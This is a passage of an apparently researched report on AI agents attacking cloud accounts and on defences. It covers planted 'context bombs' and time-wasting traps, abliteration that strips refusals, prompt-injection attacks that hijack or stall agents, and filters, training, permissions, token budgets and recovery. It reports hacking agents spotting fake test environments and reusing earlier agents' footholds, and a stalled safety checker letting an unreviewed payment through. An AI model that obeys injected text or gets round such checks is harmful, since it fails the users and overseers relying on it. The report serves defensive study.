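The 152 runs come to about 15 per model with the text and 15 without it. That is enough to show a large effect but not to prove that a defence never fails. An agent that could still succeed one time in ten would have about a 20% chance of failing 15 times in a row.

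The experiment also had no runs with an ordinary decoy, so it could not separate the effect of the text from that of the decoy. The decoy alone probably contributed little, since agents in Tracebit's next large study, which used partly different models, achieved at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs with ordinary decoys in place.

### Reasons for caution

Tracebit has a commercial interest in these results. In a June post, it called AI attackers an existential threat to its business. On 17 July, four days after publishing the research, it announced a product that offers canaries with built-in context bombs. It also published the context-bomb texts, so other people can check that they work, but attackers can also prepare for them.

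The July study did not cover Claude Fable 5, Mythos or OpenAI's models. Tracebit had Anthropic's permission to use Opus for hacking tests, but Fable's safeguards blocked the tests completely. That permission may have made Opus a more successful attacker than it would be for an ordinary customer, whose account has the usual safeguards against hacking.

Simulated accounts also cause problems. In November, Tracebit described agents that recognised its AWS environment as fake, used footholds left by earlier agents, or completed attacks that its scoring program missed. Missed attacks make a defence look better than it is, although Tracebit doesn't say that they affected the July figures.

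Attackers can adapt as well. One reader of Schneier's blog expects them to notice that their agents have stopped, check the logs and add filters. The operator of TomWikiAssist did much the same after Anthropic's test string halted that agent. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning, 2025) reports tests of 14 versions of text that hijacked an AI hacking tool. All 14 worked at first, but four layers of protection stopped every one and added less than 12 milliseconds of delay. Those texts contained commands, so the result may not apply to text that only mentions a forbidden subject. But a filter could easily detect a published context bomb by its exact wording.

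An attacker could also restart the agent with an empty context and tell it to avoid that secret. This would take only a few minutes, but the defender would already have received the alert.

A context bomb can stop the company's own agents too. Tracebit suggests choosing a text that affects other companies' models, but this leaves the account open to an intruder that uses the same model as the company. It also suggests relying on where the text is placed, because an intruder tends to open every secret, whereas a maintenance agent opens only the one it needs. That works less well if one of the company's agents audits all its secrets.

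Employees may be alarmed to find a note about biological weapons among the passwords. Early tests suggest that Tracebit can encode the text so that people can't read it at a glance but models can still decode it. The encoded version triggered refusals in about 90% of cases.

### Intruders that never refuse

Schneier objects that a context bomb "only works against agents that have guardrails", meaning safeguards that make a model refuse certain requests. He expects more attackers to use models without guardrails as more of them run models on their own computers. As of July, Tracebit had not tested such models, and said its research had focused on the most capable models available from providers.

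The usual way to make such a model is abliteration, which removes a model's capacity to refuse. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, notes that this can also make the model perform worse. Tracebit found evidence of this in September, when it compared Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, with abliterated versions of it. In 82 attacks on Tracebit's AWS account, the original gained administrator access 20.5% of the time and the abliterated versions 2.3%, which fits eight successes in 39 runs and one in 43.

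This suggests that attackers give up some ability when they remove a model's refusals, at least for now. But the original Qwen was already a weak attacker compared with Opus, which gained administrator access in 93% of runs without a context bomb. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a much stronger model without refusals would perform, which is the case Schneier's objection is about.

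Tracebit also replied with a new text that stopped both the original Qwen and an abliterated version without triggering a refusal. Removing refusals would protect an intruder from text meant to trigger them, but the model could still follow misleading text, as the agents attacking Mantis did. Another reader of Schneier's blog suggested that models without guardrails might be even easier to manipulate this way.

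### Wasting an intruder's budget

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026) tested nine traps that don't depend on refusals. Tracebit calls these context bombs too, but most of them waste the intruder's time or lead it away from real targets. One trap gives the agent encrypted files to crack in stages, and another is a slow recovery service that keeps it waiting and retrying. A third is a fake security report that labels the company's real systems as canaries.

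Seven models made 773 attacks on an AWS account, with about ten runs for each model and setup. The setups were ordinary canaries alone, each trap added separately, and all nine traps together. Agents had two hours to achieve any of nine objectives, such as reading protected data or gaining more permissions. Tracebit excluded runs that ended in a refusal or a provider's block, so those runs could not count as successes for the traps.

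With all nine traps in place, the average number of objectives per run fell from 2.48 to 0.23. The number of runs that achieved at least one objective also fell sharply:

| Model | Ordinary canaries | All nine traps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek | 39 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Astra, GLM and Opus | 31 of 31 | 13 of 30 |

In the separate tests, the fake report did the most to prevent these attacks. Used alone, it cut the successes of the four models in the first row from 39 in 40 to 2 in 40. Some of those agents believed the report and stopped early, leaving real weaknesses untouched. Encrypted files delayed GLM's first objective from an average of 4 minutes to 31.2 minutes, but GLM achieved an objective in all ten runs with or without them.

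Tracebit reports that model spending per objective achieved rose 23-fold, from $1.33 to $31.10, across the six models with complete records. This figure includes money spent on runs that achieved nothing, so it rises when more attacks fail, even if spending per run stays the same. Spending per run rose only 1.6 to 3.9 times. For Astra, a leading OpenAI model, it rose 3.9 times, from $5.55 to $21.77. Astra also achieved fewer objectives per run, 1.1 instead of 2.4, so spending per objective rose about 8.6 times, from $2.31 to $19.79.

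Even the higher price is tiny compared with what a criminal might gain from a company's cloud account. Attackers can also run several agents at once, so trapping one may not delay the others. Tracebit concludes that keeping intruders from their objectives matters more than wasting their time and money, because some attackers have plenty of both.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* supports this view. It tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks. The models got further when they could use more computing power, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. An attacker with money can therefore make up for some of the waste by buying the agent more computing power.

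Delay is still useful if the defender acts on the alert. After five minutes, agents had achieved an objective in 41 of 71 runs with ordinary canaries but in none of the 70 runs with all nine traps. Five minutes may be enough for a company that can cancel a stolen key automatically. The traps also cost the defender very little because they are fixed files and services that don't need their own model.

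Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* explains, however, that average delays can mislead because the time to a first objective covers only runs that achieved one. A trap that completely stops the slower agents can therefore appear to speed up an attack. Some traps may also help an intruder, since Astra achieved its first objective sooner with the fake report than without it.

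In one run, GLM worked out that a decoy service was effectively endless but kept investigating it. But Tracebit found more capable models harder to deceive, and it expects developers to train future models on its published research. With all nine traps in place, Astra spent an average of 81 minutes on each attack, compared with 9 minutes without them, and still achieved an objective in eight of its ten runs.

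## Defences and what they cost

Attackers can take the kinds of text that defenders use and plant them in whatever a company's own agents read. Software could catch this text at several points, from when an agent fetches a document to when somebody restarts a stalled job. Engineers designed most of the defences at these points to prevent theft and hijacking. Some do little to keep an agent running, and a few stop the agent themselves.

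### Filtering and marking untrusted text

A filter checks a document before the agent's model processes it. The simplest filters search for exact strings, like the one that TomWikiAssist's operator added to remove Anthropic's test string. Other filters are small models that developers train to recognise prompt injections. Both kinds can prevent a refusal if the trigger is a known string or an obvious order to refuse, and can catch self-copying text whose wording is known.

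Injection detectors do much worse against text that gives no orders. A hard puzzle, a false court record or a tool's request to wait gives them little to recognise. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou and colleagues kept a safety checker busy with text that read like an ordinary safety analysis. A common injection detector gave this text a less than 0.1% probability of being an attack.

Marking leaves outside text in place but shows the model where it came from. Spotlighting encloses the text in special markers, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. Either method may help a model ignore an instruction to give up or repeat a step. But they don't make a puzzle planted in the text any easier to solve, and a safety classifier still reads the marked text, so text written to trigger the classifier may still do so.

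The November 2026 study *PIPETTE* measured how such defences affect an agent's ordinary work. It used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tasks, and tested five fixed attacks on each of 420 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's task. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, under the attack that hijacked the undefended agent most often. That attack imitates the formatting that separates speakers' turns.

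| Defence | Did the attacker's task | Finished the user's task | Finished the user's task, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| Spotlighting | 45.71% | 28.33% | 57.73% |
| Sandwiching | 17.38% | 47.38% | 60.82% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 0.24% | 16.19% | 63.92% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 1.43% | 30.95% | 63.92% |
| CaMeL (separates planning from reading) | 0.95% | 33.81% | 57.73% |
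| PIPETTE (extra training) | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

PromptGuard almost eliminated the hijacking, but the agent it protected finished only 68 of its users' 420 tasks (16.19%), about half as many as it finished with no defence. When PromptGuard flags an email or web page, the software discards the whole item, including the data the agent needs for its job.

An attacker can therefore stop this agent without fooling the model, by putting a well-known injection that the detector is sure to catch into a document the job depends on. The operator might not expect this weakness, because with no attack the agent did slightly better with PromptGuard than without it.

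The size of the effect varies, but across all five attacks the agent with PromptGuard finished 25.52% of tasks on average, compared with 44.48% for the undefended agent. The undefended figure overstates that agent's performance, because it includes runs in which the agent finished both the user's task and the attacker's. Software that removed only the suspicious passage would lose less data, but it would have to find where the passage begins and ends.

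Defences also use time and tokens. MELON, a detector that runs the agent a second time with the user's request masked, used 1.4 to 1.6 times the normal number of tokens when no attacker was present. Another detector, DataSentinel, raised the average time for an office task from 4.4 to 43.8 seconds.

### Training models to resist

Developers can also train the model on injections that worked, teaching it to ignore them and finish the user's task. This should help most against text that gives orders, such as an instruction to loop or to copy a message to other agents. It has no effect on a separate safety classifier, which can still cut the model off. *PIPETTE* tested only hijacking, so its results don't show whether the same training would shorten a model's work on a hidden puzzle.

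Training on more attacks doesn't necessarily produce a stronger model. The researchers collected training examples with two published attack programs, PISmith, which succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks, and RL-Hammer, which succeeded on 33.39%. They then trained Qwen3-4B by trial and error on each collection. New attacks hijacked the PISmith-trained model in up to 19 of 40 tests and the RL-Hammer-trained model in at most 11. Training on PISmith's collection gave worse results in three of the four comparisons, probably because each program kept rewording a few tricks that worked, so its thousands of examples covered few different techniques.

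The training can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. One version of Llama 3.1 8B finished 40.21% of AgentDojo's tasks before the training and 15.46% afterwards, with no attack in either test. The researchers suspect that such models learn to abandon a task when harmless text contains a command. *PISmith* (2026), which introduced the attack program, leaves one hardened model out of its AgentDojo tests because it did so poorly on agent tasks.

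PIPETTE tries to avoid both problems. Its attack program earns an extra reward for a successful technique that is not yet in the collection. The agent then learns to check, before each action, whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect it and whether the planned tool call serves the user's goal. During training, the software compares how likely each token would be if the model were told to ignore the injection with how likely it would be if the model were told to obey it. This teaches the model which parts of a failed attempt were wrong, so it has less reason to abandon the whole task.

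The results in the table are good, but they come from attacks written in advance. For a harder test, the researchers let two attack programs rewrite each injection about 250 times. This test covered only 40 pairs of tasks, so each success moves the result by 2.5 percentage points. The researchers chose these pairs because simpler attacks had already succeeded on them against the undefended Qwen3-4B, so the figures don't estimate how often attacks would succeed in general. PIPETTE's worst result was 4 hijackings in 40 on GPT-OSS-20B, down from 37 before the training. On Qwen3.6-27B, the number of users' tasks finished under one of the attacks fell from 39 to 35.

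The attacker in that test was a small model, and stronger ones may do better. *PISmith* reports a 95% success rate against GPT-5-nano, where every fixed attack had failed. A malicious tool may also pass PIPETTE's second check, because calling the tool again appears to serve the user's goal. A model can also learn to ignore too much, like the robots that ignored real hazards once they were instructed to distrust audio.

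Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* suggests that buyers ask how often a hardened agent still finished its job, as well as how many attacks it resisted. The completion rate is the more useful number for anyone worried about disabling attacks.

### Limiting tools and permissions

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the list's advice to developers: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." The alternative is to limit what a fooled model can do.

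NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* draws on six months in which the company's security testers attacked several kinds of agent. The testers regularly used prompts to get past standing instructions, and past second models set up to judge the first. They recommend fixed rules that software enforces outside the model. Only authorised users should be able to reach an agent. It should have no command line unless it needs one, and no network access except to approved addresses. It should not have access to passwords, and the operating system should stop it from writing to any file that another program might run.

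These rules mostly address hijacking and theft, but some also protect availability. Restricting who can use an agent keeps out strangers who would send it resource-heavy prompts directly. If an agent couldn't edit its own standing instructions, the worm in *AgentWorm* couldn't persist there even if the model obeyed it, but the agent also couldn't update those instructions for legitimate reasons.

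Permissions are less effective against tool loops, and they do almost nothing to stop attacks that cause refusals or long thinking. An approved list blocks unknown tools, but an approved tool can still withhold its answer. Removing the command line could even make a tool loop more expensive for the victim, because the agents in *Clawdrain* used the command line to generate filler text cheaply.

CaMeL, one of the defences in the table, goes further by dividing the work between two models. One writes a plan from the user's request alone, and the other, which has no tools, reads the outside text. A poisoned README therefore can't add steps to the plan. But many jobs depend on what the documents contain, and when there was no attack, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed from 61.86% to 57.73%. The reading model can still refuse to process the text, and because the planning model can write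 a new plan after an error, a tool that keeps returning errors might still prolong the job.

### Checking messages between agents

A filter on outside documents never examines the messages that agents send each other. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested 14 attack routes in a six-agent system that analysed companies' financial filings. One agent coordinated the work, and the others retrieved documents, ran code, analysed data, checked compliance and wrote the output. The researchers tried 50 payloads for each route on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all now old models, and reported the highest success rate.

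Together, four defences cut the success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The table shows the main effect of each defence on its own.

| Defence | How it works | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Signed messages | Each message carries a digital signature and a record of the agents that contributed to it | Attacks through agents' messages: 31% → 2.8% |
| Boundary checks | Software checks each message's format and length and looks for instructions | Attacks through tool results: 43% → 9.5% |
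| Separate permissions | Each agent can use only the tools its role requires | Attacks on the coordinator's decisions: 28% → 16% |
| Pattern monitoring | A separate agent flags unusual recipients, volumes and sequences of messages | Attacks on the coordinator's decisions: 28% → 4.5% |

Paul and Nandy counted an attack as successful if it made an agent act outside its permitted role, for example by leaking data or skipping a compliance check. They did not measure availability, and they don't report how many jobs the six agents finished with or without the defences. In the most relevant attack route, the attacker tries to keep the coordinator from ending a compromised job. This route succeeded 24% of the time without the defences, but Paul and Nandy counted success in the same way as for the other routes and did not measure the delay or the cost.

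The 4.2% figure is also slightly uncertain, because the reported rates for the different types of attack average about 3.2% with all four defences on. The improvement is large either way, but the payloads were fixed, and Paul and Nandy expect attackers who adapt to do better.

Signatures probably wouldn't stop blocking from spreading. A signature proves which agent sent a message but doesn't show that the message is safe. An agent that CORBA has blocked sends the useless reply itself, so the software would presumably sign it like any other message. Pattern monitoring looks more promising because CORBA's repeated replies are easy to spot.

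The checks could also interrupt honest work. In the tests, the part that looks for instructions wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless text. A typical job involved 15 messages. If errors are independent and the software checks each message once, the chance of at least one false alarm in a job is

1 − 0.977¹⁵ ≈ 0.29

If the software held every message it flags, nearly a third of legitimate jobs would stall at some point. The reported delay of 225 milliseconds per job is trivial by comparison.

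### A budget for the whole task

Filters and training are meant to stop harmful text from affecting the agent. A budget limits the resources an attack can waste if those defences fail. It works against long thinking and tool loops whatever their cause, including ordinary bugs. It doesn't help against refusals, which use very few tokens.

Limiting the tokens in each call does not stop an attack that adds more calls. Suppose an operator caps each call at 30,000 tokens, counting input and output, and the software shortens the history whenever a call would exceed the cap. A simple lookup takes 6 calls averaging 15,000 tokens. A legitimate long job, such as updating a large program, takes 40 calls averaging 20,000. A malicious tool stretches a lookup to 200 calls, also averaging 20,000. Every call in all three jobs stays within the cap, but the attacked lookup uses 4 million tokens instead of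 90,000.

The operator therefore adds a budget for the whole task, and the software checks it before each call. If S is the number of tokens the task has used so far, q is the most that the next call could use, and B is the budget, the software allows the call only if

S + q ≤ B

Here q is 30,000. The table compares a tight budget with a generous one.

| Job | Tokens needed | Budget of 150,000 | Budget of 1,000,000 |
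|---|---|---|---|
| Simple lookup | 90,000 | Finishes | Finishes |
| Honest long job | 800,000 | Stops at 140,000 | Finishes |
| Attacked lookup | 4,000,000 | Stops at 140,000 | Stops at 980,000 |

The tight budget limits how much the attack costs the user, but it also stops the legitimate job after 7 of its 40 calls, so the user pays for an unfinished program. The generous budget lets that job finish but also lets an attacker make a lookup cost about eleven times as much as normal. Under either budget, the user whose lookup is attacked gets no answer.

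Separate token budgets for lookups and long jobs would help, if the software chooses between them from the user's request alone, as Kumar and colleagues suggest for limits on reasoning. *OTora* argues, however, that no fixed limit can fully separate attacks from legitimate hard tasks. An attacker who learns the limits can also use fewer tokens on each step and take more steps. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's pattern of tool calls with its usual behaviour. A lookup that normally takes 6 calls would look suspicious at 20, long before it reached a budget of a million tokens.

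What the budget counts also matters. A limit on turns lets the attacker make each turn longer, and a time limit penalises legitimate tools that are slow. A spending limit reflects the different prices of input and output tokens. Agents working on the same job should share one budget. If ten agents each have their own budget of 150,000 tokens, injected text that spreads to all of them can use 1.5 million.

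Many organisations rely on a monthly cap instead. Microsoft points out that such a cap can't stop a runaway task, because the total is known only after the task has finished. It recommends tracking every call by the run it belongs to. According to Invicti, OWASP argues in its 2026 entry on unbounded consumption that counting requests no longer protects a service, because one request can be so expensive. OWASP recommends controls that count tokens, caps on spending, and circuit breakers, which cut an agent off automatically when something goes wrong. OWASP (2026) has also taken on the Agent Control Standard, which deals with enforcing such controls while an agent runs.

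In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen and colleagues tested a detailed version of a whole-task budget. The operator divides each type of job into steps beforehand. Each step gets a single token allowance, based on how much normal runs used, and retrying the step doesn't renew it. Before every call, the software sets aside the maximum number of tokens the call could use, and afterwards it returns any that are left over. It checks the company's own records to confirm that a step is complete, rather than relying on the agent's report.

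The tests used simulated customer-service jobs for airlines, shops, phone companies and banks. With no attack, agents running on Qwen3.8-Flash finished 76% of jobs and used almost the same number of tokens with or without the budgets. When a tool returned one enormous result, the budgets cut average use from about 913,000 tokens to 211,000, but slightly fewer jobs succeeded.

Budgets had limited benefit against the other attacks. When a tool repeatedly filled the context with junk, budgets cut token use by 22.5% in the heaviest attack, but only 43% of jobs succeeded, compared with 57% without budgets. Repeated false errors raised token use by only about a fifth in the unprotected system, so budgets had little to save. Even so, success fell from 76% to 43% without budgets and to 48% with them. The operator must also be able to define each step and check its result, which is feasible for changing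 a flight but much harder for open-ended research.

### When a check gives no answer

A budget or time limit can also cut off the safety check. The software then has to either allow the action (fail open) or block it (fail closed), like a malware scanner that gets no verdict.

Zhou and colleagues tried both in *From Shield to Target*. A shopping agent attempted ten tasks on a test website, and a separate model had to approve each action. Hidden text in the pages made that model reason for far longer than usual. The agent finished five of the ten tasks without the attack and four with it. The researchers then limited each check to 30 seconds.

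When a late check counted as approval, the agent finished six tasks, but in one of them the checks on ten of eleven steps timed out, and the agent submitted an unreviewed payment. When it counted as a veto, the software blocked 34 of 55 actions, and the agent finished only three tasks. With ten tasks, a difference of one or two could easily be chance. The unreviewed payment and the blocked actions are better evidence, because they follow directly from the rule.

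A better checker won't necessarily solve this. Zhou and colleagues argue that more capable models get stuck for longer because they follow the planted structure more faithfully, but their comparison of models on the shopping site gives this argument little support. The same text made GPT-4o-mini's checks take 27.6 times as long, but those of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, only 6.9 times as long.

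A refusal raises the same problem, because the checker has not determined whether the item is safe. Software should therefore record each check as "safe", "unsafe" or "no result". An item with no result should go to another check, as Cohen recommends for suspicious packages. Counting a refusal as "unsafe" would avoid wrongly passing a Hades package, but it would also let an attacker block legitimate work by planting a trigger in it.

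Programmers need to take some care to detect refusals. According to Anthropic, when a customer submits many requests to Claude as a batch, the service lists a refused request among those that succeeded. In Anthropic's service for running agents, a refused turn can carry the same code as one that ended normally, so the software must also check a second field.

The next check should not share the first one's weakness, so a fixed rule is better than a second model behind the same classifier. If every check fails, whether the agent proceeds should depend on how much harm the action could do. A payment or a software installation can wait for a person to review it. An agent that is only reading a public page could reasonably continue, because blocking every such step would cause the outage the attacker wants.

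### Recovering the task

Recovery is the main defence against refusals, since budgets and permissions don't prevent them. In the recruiter's case, the software would set aside the eleventh CV but keep the notes on the first ten candidates.

Copies of the harmful text may remain elsewhere. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) warns that poisoned histories, notes and logs can affect later sessions. This probably happened to TomWikiAssist. A clean restart needs a saved copy of the work from before the agent read the harmful text, or at least a record of which later notes drew on that text.

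Developers can also retry a refused request on a different model. Anthropic recommends this because the same model will usually refuse again, and its service can automatically pass the request to another Claude model. But the second model may also refuse because of the same text, as TabooRAG's success across different models suggests. If a classifier caused the refusal, a model from another company may be a better choice. If the fallback model is easier to hijack than the first, an attacker could deliberately provoke a refusal to move the job there.

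The best evidence that recovery works comes from Chen and colleagues. Their system reserves part of the total budget for retries. When it interrupts a step, it builds a new context from verified progress and leaves out the isolated text. The table shows the share of jobs that succeeded, averaged over attacks of different strengths.

| Attack | Without recovery | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Junk that stays in the context | 21% | 58% |
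| Oversized tool result | 23% | 64% |
| Repeated errors | 31% | 55% |

Without recovery, the budgets limited the bill but left most jobs unfinished. The retries used less than 40% of the reserve on average. Because nothing can refill the reserve, an attacker can't turn recovery into another loop. In the earlier example, the operator could hold back 150,000 of the million tokens. The attacked lookup would then stop after 840,000 tokens, and the reserve would cover a clean second attempt that needs 90,000.

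A retry can do damage if the first attempt got further than the software detected. An agent that stopped just after sending a payment could send it again. Chen and colleagues' system checks the company's records first and doesn't repeat an action if it can't establish what happened.

The software must also remember which document it set aside, or the next attempt may fetch it again. But if it excludes documents automatically, an attacker with access to a shared folder could add a trigger to a rival's CV so that the agent leaves that candidate out. The recruiter therefore still has to read the CVs that the agent could not process.
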